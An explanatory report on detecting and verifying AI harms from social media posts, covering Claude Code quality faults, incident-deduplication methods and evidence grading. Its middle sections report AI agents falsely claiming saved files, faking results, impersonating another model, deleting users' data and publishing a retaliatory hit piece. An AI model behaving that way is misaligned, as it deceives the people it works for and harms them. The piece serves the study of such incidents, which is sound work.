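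This method can find only sarcasm that somebody comments on. Shmueli and colleagues collected 15,000 sarcastic tweets in 48 days, a tiny number for the whole of Twitter. A monitor also needs to know whether the reported harm happened, not just whether the author was sarcastic. Replies such as "no, it really did this" or "relax, I made it up" would be more useful, and the method can find them with a different search phrase. The monitor would need to return to each post after people had had time to reply. Neither 2026 study did this, since the X study's scoring model processed one post at a time and the Reddit study left out all comments.

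People who check a sample of the discarded posts should group those rejected as jokes separately. The X study's scoring model already marked each post as humorous or not, so the team could draw such a sample without running anything again. The first screening model recorded only a rating, so its prompt would also have to ask for a reason.

The reviewers should include people who know the forum and its jokes, and at least two of them should read each post. They also need a "can't tell" option, because forcing a choice would hide how often the text is ambiguous.

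## Formulaic complaints, duplicate posts and organised campaigns

After a flood, similar posts usually corroborate each other. If ten households on one street report water indoors, each has seen it firsthand, and a rescue team can merge the posts that give the same address. Similar posts about AI are harder to interpret. Ten of them may come from ten users who each ran into the same fault, ten people repeating one story, people who complain every week that a chatbot has got worse, or one person with ten accounts.

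Complaints that an AI product "got dumber" are so common that a few more mean little. In the Reddit study, the "user frustration" category contains 259,820 posts, which is 45 percent of the harm posts and about 476 a day over 18 months. Rowe and colleagues define the category to include general product degradation as well as slow responses and interface flaws. A report that a model suddenly got worse can therefore end up among thousands of posts about formatting.

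Some of these complaints are correct. Users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of a decline in quality in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, and the company eventually confirmed it both times. These episodes did not involve injuries, but they are useful test cases because Anthropic published what had gone wrong and when.

### Two waves of complaints that proved right

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* together describe six faults. The three from 2026 affected the company's coding assistant Claude Code and two related products.

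| Fault | When | Affected | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025, main fix on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, broken code |
| Compiler error in choosing the next word | From 25 August 2025, fixes on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | A prompt that worked once could fail the next time |
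| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| Earlier reasoning lost | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | The same models, in sessions left idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits running out early |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The routing error of August 2025 initially affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load across its servers misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change, partly because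 it had no clear way to match online reports to recent changes in its systems.

About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. A monitor that saw users contradicting each other might have dismissed the complaints, although both groups were describing their experience accurately. The other two faults caused different symptoms on different models. Anthropic, quoted by InfoQ, describes "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

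Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the final answer can miss a faulty step. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic* (2025), a post about the company's report. Public posts gave the engineers examples they couldn't otherwise see. Anthropic thanked users in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, for detailed reports that had helped it isolate two of the bugs.

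In the spring of 2026, Anthropic took longer to accept that something was wrong. It began investigating complaints in early March, but had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback. For weeks its public statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). The company published its full account on 23 April, 50 days after the first of the three changes, but didn't say what share of users they had affected.

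The bug that discarded earlier reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. The company later ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3 percent drop on one of them, and removed the instruction. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" had made it possible to find and fix the problems.

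Users were less reliable about causes. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that in 2025 some users suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude or secretly swapping the models. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand. Only the company could check this, and it had an interest in the answer. Its admissions are stronger evidence than its denials, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

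### Complaints without a confirmed fault

The closest thing to a documented false alarm dates from August 2024, when users said that Claude had become less helpful. In a statement that Willison quoted, Anthropic's Alex Albert wrote that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that the company hadn't changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the system that ran it. The complaints may well have been unfounded, but an initial investigation is weak evidence of that. In 2026, Anthropic's first checks failed to reproduce faults that turned out to be real.

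In the 2026 case, Nolan quotes a user who responded to the 23 April account by saying that Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days. According to Anthropic, all three problems had ended by 20 April. Either the user had an ordinary run of poor results, or there was another fault that nobody had found.

None of the three faults was active between the fix of 10 April and the new instruction of 16 April. Comparing complaints from those six days with complaints from the weeks before and after would therefore give a rough idea of habitual complaining, meaning how many people complain when no known fault exists. The estimate would be too high if people were still describing earlier problems or hadn't installed the version that contained the fix.

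### What distinguishes a fault from habitual complaint

An unusual number of complaints is the simplest sign of a fault, but it can appear late. Suppose users normally post 200 complaints a day about a model, and a fault adds complaints in proportion to the requests it affects. If it adds 100 a day when it affects 16 percent of requests, it adds only five when it affects 0.8 percent. Nobody would notice five more, because the daily total normally varies by more than that. The routing error roughly fits this pattern, since it was active for more than three weeks before the spike. How large a rise must be to be statistically meaningful also depends on how many people are using the product.

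Specific symptoms can reveal a fault much sooner than the total number of complaints can. Hardly anyone complains of Thai characters in an English answer when nothing is wrong, so three such posts in a day would justify an investigation even if the total hadn't changed. People post "It got dumber" every day, and it could describe any of the six faults. A monitor could therefore ignore the total at first and look for symptoms that were rare the month before.

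A monitoring system shouldn't assume that each symptom has its own cause. Anthropic believes the bug that made Claude Code forgetful also caused the separate complaints about usage limits running out. The Reddit study's taxonomy puts forgetfulness under technical glitches and restrictive usage limits under frustration with subscriptions. Someone tracking each category separately might have seen two small rises instead of one larger one.

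A shared date or version helps connect such reports. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. A monitor could record the model, the version and the date the trouble began, then compare these with the company's list of product changes. Anthropic had told users about the lower default effort in a message inside Claude Code, but some missed it. One developer on the forum Hacker News learned of the change only after output quality had dropped sharply, and lost about a day's work.

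Overlapping faults make this harder. On 29 March 2026, a user could have been affected by the lower default, the loss of earlier reasoning, or both. Complaints continued after one problem was fixed, and those that remained could have looked like habit. The instruction to write less came six days after Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug.

Users who weren't exposed to a fault can serve as a comparison group. In 2025, the routing error affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults affected neither service. In 2026, programmers who called Claude directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. If complaints rose just as much among these groups as among Claude Code users, people were probably reacting to each other's posts. If they rose only among Claude Code users, a fault would be more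 likely. The comparison would be rough, because many users don't mention how they reach the model and the groups use it for different work.

### What logs can and can't settle

Logs are stronger evidence of a decline than impressions, but they can still mislead people about its cause. In early April 2026, a senior AI executive at AMD complained that Claude Code was unusable for complex engineering. According to an analysis of logs from many sessions, included in the complaint, the model's "thinking depth" had fallen by about 67 percent by late February.

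Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users in February. This affected only the display, he wrote, but a locally stored transcript would no longer contain the reasoning, so the analysis may have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Cherny also named two changes that did affect how long the model thought. On 9 February, Anthropic had begun letting the model decide this for itself, and on 3 March it had lowered the default effort. (The company's later account dates the second change to 4 March.)

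The lower default can't explain a drop that had already happened by late February. The change of 9 February might explain some of it, but Anthropic's later account doesn't list that change as a fault. The executive was therefore right that Claude Code had got worse by April, but the earlier decline may have been smaller than it appeared in the logs.

Outside measurements were mixed. According to Nolan, the head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security company, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1. That hardly shows a decline, but Veracode compared models, and the faults were in the software around them. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints reflected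 real problems and that the models themselves weren't to blame.

### How the X study merged duplicate posts

Anyone counting incidents has to treat one widely shared story as a single event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used three stages to merge their 895 credible reports into 698 incidents.

They began by comparing the short summaries that their scoring model had written of what the AI system did in each post. A program turned each summary into a list of weights for its words and two-word phrases, with higher weights for phrases that were rare in the other summaries. It then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

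$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights of phrase $i$ in the two summaries. The result is 0 if the summaries have no phrases in common and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions. The program grouped posts whose average similarity was at least 0.45, which left 809 groups. If every phrase had the same weight and each summary contained 20 phrases, two summaries with a similarity of 0.45 would share nine phrases.

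The next stage was meant to find accounts of the same event in different words. It merged two groups if they mentioned the same product and the same type of action (such as Claude deleting data), all their posts fell within a 60-day period, and their average similarity was at least 0.15. In the simplified example, a similarity of 0.15 means sharing only three phrases out of 20. This stage made 119 merges and left 690 groups.

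Finally, the researchers reviewed the groups with three or more posts, including 14 viral incidents. They call this a "manual review", but they may have used Claude Opus 4.6 for some of it, since their software list includes the model for this task. The corrections raised the total from 690 to 698.

Most of the reduction came from a few stories. The largest was an incident in which the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted a user's email. It accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, about an eighth, and merging them into one accounted for 111 of the 197 posts removed overall.

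### Two opposite mistakes

The automatic stages sometimes merged separate incidents. They combined six posts about Claude deleting different users' data, including a database, a set of bookmarks and a Downloads folder. The first and last posts were 67 days apart, so the 60-day rule should have kept them separate. But each could be merged with a post from 18 January, 22 days after the first and 45 days before the last, so the program treated all six as one incident. The review split them into six incidents.

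This mistake becomes more likely as a harm becomes more common. If a popular assistant deletes a different user's files every two weeks, another post will always appear within 60 days and extend the chain. The automatic count could then stay at one while the number of victims grew, and only the review would prevent this. Comparing summaries adds to the risk, because a summary of the AI system's behaviour may leave out the details that distinguish one victim from another.

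The opposite mistake is to count one incident several times. The automatic stages left two groups about an OpenClaw agent that had published a blog post shaming a software maintainer, because one group was mainly about the blog post and the other was mainly about the agent's return under a different persona. The review merged them.

It also introduced mistakes of this kind, such as splitting five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents. By the study's descriptions, two of the posts were about a deleted production database, two were about a wiped codebase, and one was a round-up of failures by several AI agents. These look like two incidents and a round-up. Counting the later posts as new incidents also gives them the wrong dates, since the database deletion appears in both October and December.

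The reviewers didn't apply the time limit consistently either. They treated a span of more than 60 days as a sign that posts described different events, but they counted 11 posts about Claude deleting a home directory as one incident even though the posts spanned 90 days. People may have been retelling one famous story, or the same thing may have happened to somebody else.

The study describes nine groups that remained merged after the review. They contain 161 posts, so they account for 152 of the 197 posts removed. All the other merges removed only 45 posts, so even if all those merges were wrong, the total would rise only to 743. The published figures set no similar limit on how many duplicates the procedure missed. It recognises only 20 product or company names, and neither Amazon nor its coding tool Kiro is among them, although Kiro features in one of the study's examples of serious harm.

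Merging similar posts would hide the evidence of a fault like those in Claude Code. Thousands of people may post much the same complaint about the same product within 60 days, each describing a separate bad experience, and the X study's rules could merge them all into one incident. A monitor should therefore record how many posts are in each merged group and how many distinct people were affected. It should also record any suspected common cause separately, so that six deletions still count as six incidents while an engineer investigates whether one bug caused them all.

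The Reddit study has the opposite problem. Rowe and colleagues merged similar concepts when they built their taxonomy, but they describe no step for merging posts about the same event. That suits a study of what people are talking about, but if 112 Reddit users each posted about the same deleted inbox, the trend charts would include all 112 posts.

### Copied and machine-written posts

A campaign can make a complaint look widespread by having many accounts post the same text. Exact copies are easy to find, and a program can detect slightly edited ones by comparing runs of five words:

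$$J(A,B)=\frac{\text{five-word runs that appear in both posts}}{\text{five-word runs that appear in either post}}$$

If two posts each contain 40 different runs and share 30 of them, there are 50 different runs in total and $J$ is 0.6. Two people who independently describe a lost folder would rarely share that many. But if two people each write only "Claude got so much dumber this week", their posts would score 1 even though neither copied anything, so the method works poorly on short stock complaints.

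It also works poorly if the organiser asks a language model to word every post differently. The monitor then has to check the accounts, for example whether many are new, post at the same times, or write about nothing else. Privacy measures can make this harder. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames and user IDs before showing posts to reviewers, and Rowe and colleagues are releasing only summaries, which don't preserve copied wording. A study could replace each username with a random code before anyone sees the posts. Reviewers could then tell whether 50 posts came from 50 accounts or from two, without knowing whose they were.

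People who take part in a coordinated campaign can still have a real grievance. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it initially withdrew the older GPT-4o, and many users wrote that they had lost a companion. Rowe and colleagues report that the company briefly brought GPT-4o back after the backlash, then retired it permanently in February 2026. Posts about this grief spiked in both months. If some of those users agreed on a slogan or encouraged others to post, the number of posts would be a less reliable measure of how many people felt the grief. A monitor could count posts that describe the author's own experience separately from those that only repeat a demand.

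The fact that a complaint is machine-written isn't enough reason to dismiss it either. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AMD executive's report by analysing its own session logs, according to a line a commenter quoted in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. A filter for machine-written posts might have removed one of the most detailed complaints of the episode. It would have been better to keep the report and check the logs, especially since Cherny thought Claude might have misread them.

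Rowe and colleagues describe their data as "organic, unprompted posts", but they acknowledge that platforms increasingly contain AI-generated content, and their description of the method mentions no test for it. Such a test would have to separate posts that people wrote with an AI system's help from posts by automated accounts, because someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about a lost folder is still reporting a real loss. A similar complaint invented by an automated account may read exactly the same.

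## Checking whether a reported harm happened

A classifier can identify what a post claims but not whether the claim is true, because a true report and a convincing fake may contain the same words. Checking the claim requires evidence from outside the post, which disaster teams can often find within hours. People monitoring AI harms also have to determine what kind of failure occurred.

### How disaster teams check reports

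A second witness helps only if that person saw the event too. Odds show why:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{post})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{post})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{post}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{post}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose a rumour that a bridge has collapsed has a 20 percent chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4), and a local person is six times as likely to post about a collapse if it happened than if it didn't. One such post raises the chance to 60 percent. A second, independent post raises it to 90 percent, but a repost of the first would barely change it.

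To check a photograph, people compare it with maps, street views and weather records, and search for older copies. Two pictures shared during Hurricane Harvey both looked unlikely, and only outside evidence could show which was real. One showed care home residents in floodwater, and the city's emergency coordinator could vouch for it because he
 knew about the evacuation separately. The other showed a shark swimming along a flooded Houston highway. A search for older copies exposed it as an edited image that had already circulated during earlier storms.

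River gauges and seismometers automatically provide evidence about some reported harms, but people do most of the checking. Imran and colleagues quote a 2011 US Congressional Research Service report that found it uncertain how many staff an agency would need to monitor several sites, verify incoming information and reply. Volunteer networks such as the Standby Task Force do some of this work.

Researchers have also tried to automate this checking. In *Information Credibility on Twitter*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011) trained a classifier on features of tweets, the accounts that posted them and how they spread. People labelled the training examples by how credible they seemed, so the classifier learned to predict what readers would believe, which isn't always what happened. It would probably also do badly on AI harms, because somebody with 30 followers who has lost a folder may get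 no replies, while an invented story can spread widely.

### Evidence that an AI system did something

A chatbot's share link is the closest thing to a gauge reading, because the company's own website displays the conversation. The link is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it may leave out instructions saved in the user's account settings or details stored from earlier conversations, either of which could explain a strange answer.

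Even a complete transcript may not show what the system did. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 twice told a user that it had saved files to disk when it hadn't, and the data was lost. In another, the chatbot Grok for months described review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. If an AI agent writes "I have deleted your database", someone still needs to check the database to confirm that the deletion happened.

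Logs of the commands an agent ran are more useful than the agent's account of them. A log on the user's computer can be incomplete, or the user can edit it, so a checker should compare it with a separate record, such as a backup, a bill or an email. One report in the X study, about an OpenClaw agent that published malicious software packages, had no transcript. The study included it because the user had posted what appears to be an authentic email exchange with a malware expert.

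A checker can also try to make the failure happen again. This requires the exact prompt, the model and version, the date and any files the system was using. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Failing to reproduce a reported failure in 20 attempts is weak evidence that the report is false, because the failure may be rare. If it occurs 2 percent of the time, 20 attempts have only a 33 percent chance of producing it, and a checker would need 149 attempts to reach 95 percent. The evidence is weaker still if the product has changed since the report. The last of the Claude Code faults in spring 2026 lasted four days, so anyone who tested a week later was testing different software.

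Reproducing a reported deletion shows that the product can delete files against instructions, which is what an engineer needs to know, but it doesn't show that the user who reported it lost anything. Similar reports from other users don't show that either.

### Four questions that need separate answers

Share links and original logs are most useful for checking whether the exchange occurred. A monitor then has to establish whether an AI system caused the harm, and which one. In another incident from the X study, an agent running Moonshot's Kimi model failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. A user who never discovered this would have blamed the wrong company for any mistakes. People can also blame an AI system for something a colleague did, or a colleague for something an AI system did.

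It can be hard to tell what kind of failure occurred. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misread the request, lost track of an earlier instruction, or pursued a goal that conflicted with its user's. To distinguish between these, a checker can look at whether the earlier instruction was still available to the model, whether clearer wording prevents the deletion, and whether the agent tried to hide what it did.

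Asking the agent is much less reliable. Several incidents in the X study include a confession. In one, a coding agent said it had faked results "so you'd stop being angry". Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its output, so incidents that rest mainly on such reasoning need extra caution. An explanation given afterwards, to an angry user who has suggested a motive, needs at least as much caution.

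Even when a post accurately reports what an AI system did, harm may not have followed. A deleted database may be restored from a backup within an hour, and a user may ignore dangerous advice. In other cases, the harm is certain but its cause is disputed. The most severe case in the X study is a lawsuit alleging that an OpenAI chatbot validated a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide. Records can establish the deaths, but not what part the chatbot played in them.

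### What the X study could rule out

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways a report could mislead them. The transcript could be fake, the user could exaggerate or lie about the context, an ordinary error could look like scheming, or the behaviour could come from an experiment. Their main defence against all four is the scoring model's prompt, which instructs the model to mark down promotions and unclear context, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Before giving a score of 7 or more, the model must consider whether a sceptical safety researcher "seeing only this post" would find the incident genuine and noteworthy.

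This checks whether a report is plausible, so a well-made fake can pass. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents, but they acknowledge that some reports may still be inauthentic and suggest contacting the people who posted them. They compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. Those reports are useful as a group even though nobody can vouch for each one. The comparison is fair when the aim is to find something to investigate. It gives less support to the figure of 698 incidents, because nobody knows what share of them would be confirmed if checked.

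Checking a random 50 of the 698 incidents would give an estimate of how many happened. At half an hour each, that would take 25 hours, compared with about 350 for the full set. If 40 of the 50 were confirmed, the share for the full set would probably lie between about 67 and 89 percent. People are most likely to cite the 30 incidents that scored 7 or 8, and checking those would take another 15 hours.

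Ordinary error is harder to rule out than forgery. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the more severe harms they found are difficult to attribute to strategic scheming. Google's coding tool Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, erased a user's whole drive, including years of photographs. Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of student submissions. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Amazon's Kiro deleted and rebuilt an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The researchers say that in the database deletions, the token transfer and the outage, the system may simply have misunderstood an instruction or failed to foresee the consequences.

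That admission seems inconsistent with the study's scoring rules, which count an incident only if a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than an ordinary one. The scoring model may have applied these rules less strictly than instructed, perhaps because the losses were so large. These cases are much better evidence that AI agents destroy people's data than that they scheme. The data destruction is also the more useful finding for monitoring harms in general.

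### The matplotlib case

People on both sides of the X study's highest-scoring incident, which scored 8, published evidence about it. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with around 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. On 12 February, Simon Willison judged that the proposal was "clearly AI generated" and that the account was running on OpenClaw. Willison (2026) could link to the proposal itself, so there was little doubt that the exchange had occurred.

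It was less clear who had decided to attack Shambaugh. In the forensic instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he used public GitHub data to reconstruct the account's activity. The account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. One person could not easily keep that up, so the pattern suggests that software was running, but it can't show whether a person told the software to attack him.

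Shambaugh also asked the owner to come forward, and suggested they prove ownership by sending him a unique key and posting the same key on one of the agent's accounts, which only someone who controlled the account could do. This method also works for anonymous sources. A monitor could use it to confirm that a person reporting a harm controls the account involved.

The operator came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's blog. They described a "social experiment" in which the agent looked for bugs in scientific software and mostly managed itself, while they sent it messages of five to ten words. They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before publication. One sentence of the post reads "I did tell it what to say", probably because a "not" is missing. They also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a programming "God" and said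 it shouldn't "stand down", but contained nothing about attacking people. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* notes that the operator apologised but didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh weighed this evidence in a later post on The Shamblog and gave odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it |
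|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | Long posts appeared faster than a person could research and write them; their style differs from the operator's; the agent later apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout, is anonymous, and may have invented the statement and the file |
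| A human posed as an AI agent | 5% | No such attack was known before, and many "agents" elsewhere have turned out to be people |

The last possibility is plausible. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a huge amount of activity by humans posing as AI on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh cites an early estimate of 54 percent.

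The 75 percent covers two different failures. The operator may have written a combative personality file and then neglected to supervise the agent, or the agent may have rewritten the file itself, as OpenClaw's default instructions allow. The operator said they didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. A full history of the file would help settle which happened, but outsiders have logs only of the agent's activity on GitHub. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company's logs would show everything the agent did.

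The X study says further investigation "appears to indicate" strategic misalignment rather than malicious prompting. That matches Shambaugh's best guess, though he gave a one in five chance that the operator was behind it. Both assessments rely on a file that only the operator could supply. The agent published a nearly identical copy on a blog, but this is weak corroboration because the operator could post there too.

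Press coverage didn't provide independent confirmation either. Ars Technica withdrew an article about the case after finding that it contained AI-generated quotations falsely attributed to Shambaugh.

### Fake search answers and unconfirmed layoffs

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States. People soon shared screenshots of absurd answers, some real and some fake. The real ones included advice to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat a small rock every day. Google said that several of the most alarming answers, on subjects such as smoking during pregnancy, had never appeared.

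Plausibility didn't help in judging whether the screenshots were real, because advice to eat rocks sounds made up. Repeating the search helped only slightly more, because the summaries varied and Google was removing bad ones as people found them, so a genuine error could be gone by the time anyone checked. Google had the records, but it also had an interest in calling screenshots fake. A copy of the results page saved by someone other than the person who posted the screenshot would have been much stronger evidence.

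A claim from July 2026 got into an official database with less support than those screenshots. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that collects AI incidents from news coverage and uses AI to summarise and label them. One entry, the OECD's *AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs* (2026), is about a viral Reddit post claiming that a mid-sized software company had laid off more than 90 percent of its developers, leaving eight, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could do most of their work.

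The monitor's explanation calls the information "unverified and anonymous" but still labels it an incident, on the grounds that the description clearly links an AI system to job losses. The label therefore describes what would have happened if the post were true. The headline omits this doubt and states that the system "leads to" layoffs. By contrast, the AI Incident Database lists *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) under a headline saying that the agent "allegedly" published the attack on Shambaugh, although the evidence in that case is far better.

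No evidence has surfaced that confirms or refutes the layoffs. The timing gives some reason for doubt, because the entry is dated 9 July, a week after IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had returned from a government-ordered pause and that satire about it was going viral. But nothing shows that the post was part of that satire, and companies do cut jobs because of AI.

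The eight remaining developers are less than 10 percent of the original team, so the company must have had more than 80 developers and laid off more than 72. A checker who knew the company's name could look for records of the layoffs. In the United States, for example, larger employers generally have to notify officials before layoffs of that size, and many states publish the notices. But the entry names neither a company nor a country, so a checker would have to start by contacting the person who posted.

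The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 16,300 incidents and hazards that month, and its severity label doesn't record how well supported each one is. An entry from the previous day, also labelled an incident, reports a lawsuit in which a former Mayo Clinic director alleges retaliation for raising concerns about AI and patient safety. These allegations are also unproven, but a named person made them in court, where the clinic can respond. Counting the monitor's entries gives the lawsuit and the Reddit post equal weight.

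### Grading the evidence

A monitor could grade the evidence for each report separately from any score for severity.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim only | Somebody says that it happened |
| 2. Supplied evidence | Someone involved provides a screenshot, file or log that nobody else can check |
| 3. Original record | A checker has opened a share link, or examined a complete log where it was created |
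| 4. Independent evidence | A separate witness or record, such as a backup or a public code repository, supports the claim |
| 5. Confirmed by the operator | The operator confirms it from records, or admits it against their own interest |

The X study's 0 to 9 scale can't do this job, because a perfectly documented accident scores only 1.

Each of the four questions needs its own grade, as the matplotlib case shows:

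| Question | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the exchange occur? | 5 | GitHub has a public record, and the operator admits that the account was theirs |
| Did an AI system write the attack? | 4 | The activity data supports it without relying on the operator's word |
| Did it act without direction? | 2 | The evidence is mainly the operator's statement and the file they supplied |
| Did harm follow? | 4 | The attack was public; Shambaugh says that his efforts to limit the damage have worked "for now" |

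The operator's statement gets a 5 only for admitting that the account was theirs, because that admission exposed them to blame. Their claim that the agent acted alone reduced their blame, so it needs independent support. The same rule would apply to a company that admits an outage but blames its customers for it.

A grade can change as evidence arrives, so a monitor should keep the earlier grades to show readers what it knew at the time. A 5 may bring legal reporting duties for the operator. The layoffs claim would get a 1 on all four questions. The monitor could keep it on file in case a former employee comes forward, but shouldn't add it to a total of jobs lost to AI.

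## Telling a rise in harm from a rise in posting

If a monitor's list of confirmed reports doubles in a month, AI systems may have become more harmful, but people may also have used them more or become more willing to post. For earthquakes, the events that posts detect best, researchers can tell a change in shaking from a change in posting because seismometers record shaking whether or not anyone tweets about it.

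### Detecting earthquakes from tweets

*Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, 2010) describes a system that searched Japanese tweets every three seconds for words such as "earthquake" and "shaking". A classifier separated reports of an earthquake from tweets about other things, such as an earthquake conference. About 35 percent of the tweets it accepted were false positives, so the system needed several tweets before it sent an alert. If the errors are independent, the chance that all $n$ tweets are false positives is $0.35^n$. With three tweets, this chance is about 4 percent, so the estimated probability of an earthquake passes the system's 95 percent threshold for emailing users.

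Over two months in 2009, the system detected 70 of the 78 earthquakes that reached intensity 2 on the Japanese scale and 24 of the 25 that reached intensity 3, which most people indoors can feel. It usually sent its emails within a minute, while official announcements took about six minutes to appear on television.

The calculation works only if people tweet because they felt the shaking, not because they read about it. Sakaki and colleagues tested this by looking for users who posted about an event soon after someone they followed had. This was rare for earthquakes and typhoons but common for the release of a new Nintendo game. A viral story about an AI system spreads like news of the game, so the formula would count the 112 posts about one deleted inbox in the X study as if each came from a separate witness.

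The US Geological Survey tried a simpler method that doesn't need a classifier. Earle, Bowden and Guy (2011), in *Twitter earthquake detection*, counted tweets containing "earthquake" or its equivalent in several other languages. They discarded retweets, replies and anything with a link, because those tend to come from people who have only heard about the earthquake. They then compared the latest minute with the hour before it:

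$$C=\frac{\text{STA}}{m\times\text{LTA}+b}$$

STA, the short-term average, is the number of tweets in the last minute. LTA, the long-term average, is the average number per minute over the preceding 60 minutes. The program reports an earthquake when $C$ exceeds 1. With $m=4$ and $b=10$, more than 10 tweets in a minute trigger a detection if nobody was tweeting about earthquakes beforehand. If people were already posting five a minute, it takes more than 30, and if they were posting 20 a minute, perhaps because of an earlier earthquake, it takes more than 90.

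Earle and colleagues tried three settings:

| Setting | Confirmed earthquakes | Possible earthquakes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive ($m=2$, $b=5$) | 61 | 10 | 75 |
| Moderate ($m=4$, $b=10$) | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Conservative ($m=19$, $b=9$) | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The two false alarms at the moderate setting came from an earthquake drill in California and the sonic boom of a landing space shuttle. About three quarters of the detections came within two minutes. The researchers chose the settings using the same tweets they tested them on, so the detector would probably do somewhat worse on new data. (They give the period as five months, but also say the tweets run from August to the end of November 2009.)

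The Survey's catalogue lists 5,175 earthquakes for the same period, so the detector missed more than 99 percent of them. Most were too weak for anyone to feel or happened far from people. Missing them hardly matters to a relief agency, but it makes the number of earthquakes detected through Twitter a very poor guide to how many occurred.

### Why the rule misses slow harms

The detector also missed a large earthquake near Samoa in September 2009. Earle and colleagues collected no immediate tweets from Samoa, and the number of tweets elsewhere rose gradually as the news spread. This result satisfied them because they wanted to detect shaking, not news coverage. But many AI harms would also produce a slow rise in posts instead of an immediate jump. People become dependent on chatbots at different times, and even a fault with a definite start can take time to show up, as when complaints about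 Claude spiked more than three weeks after a routing error began.

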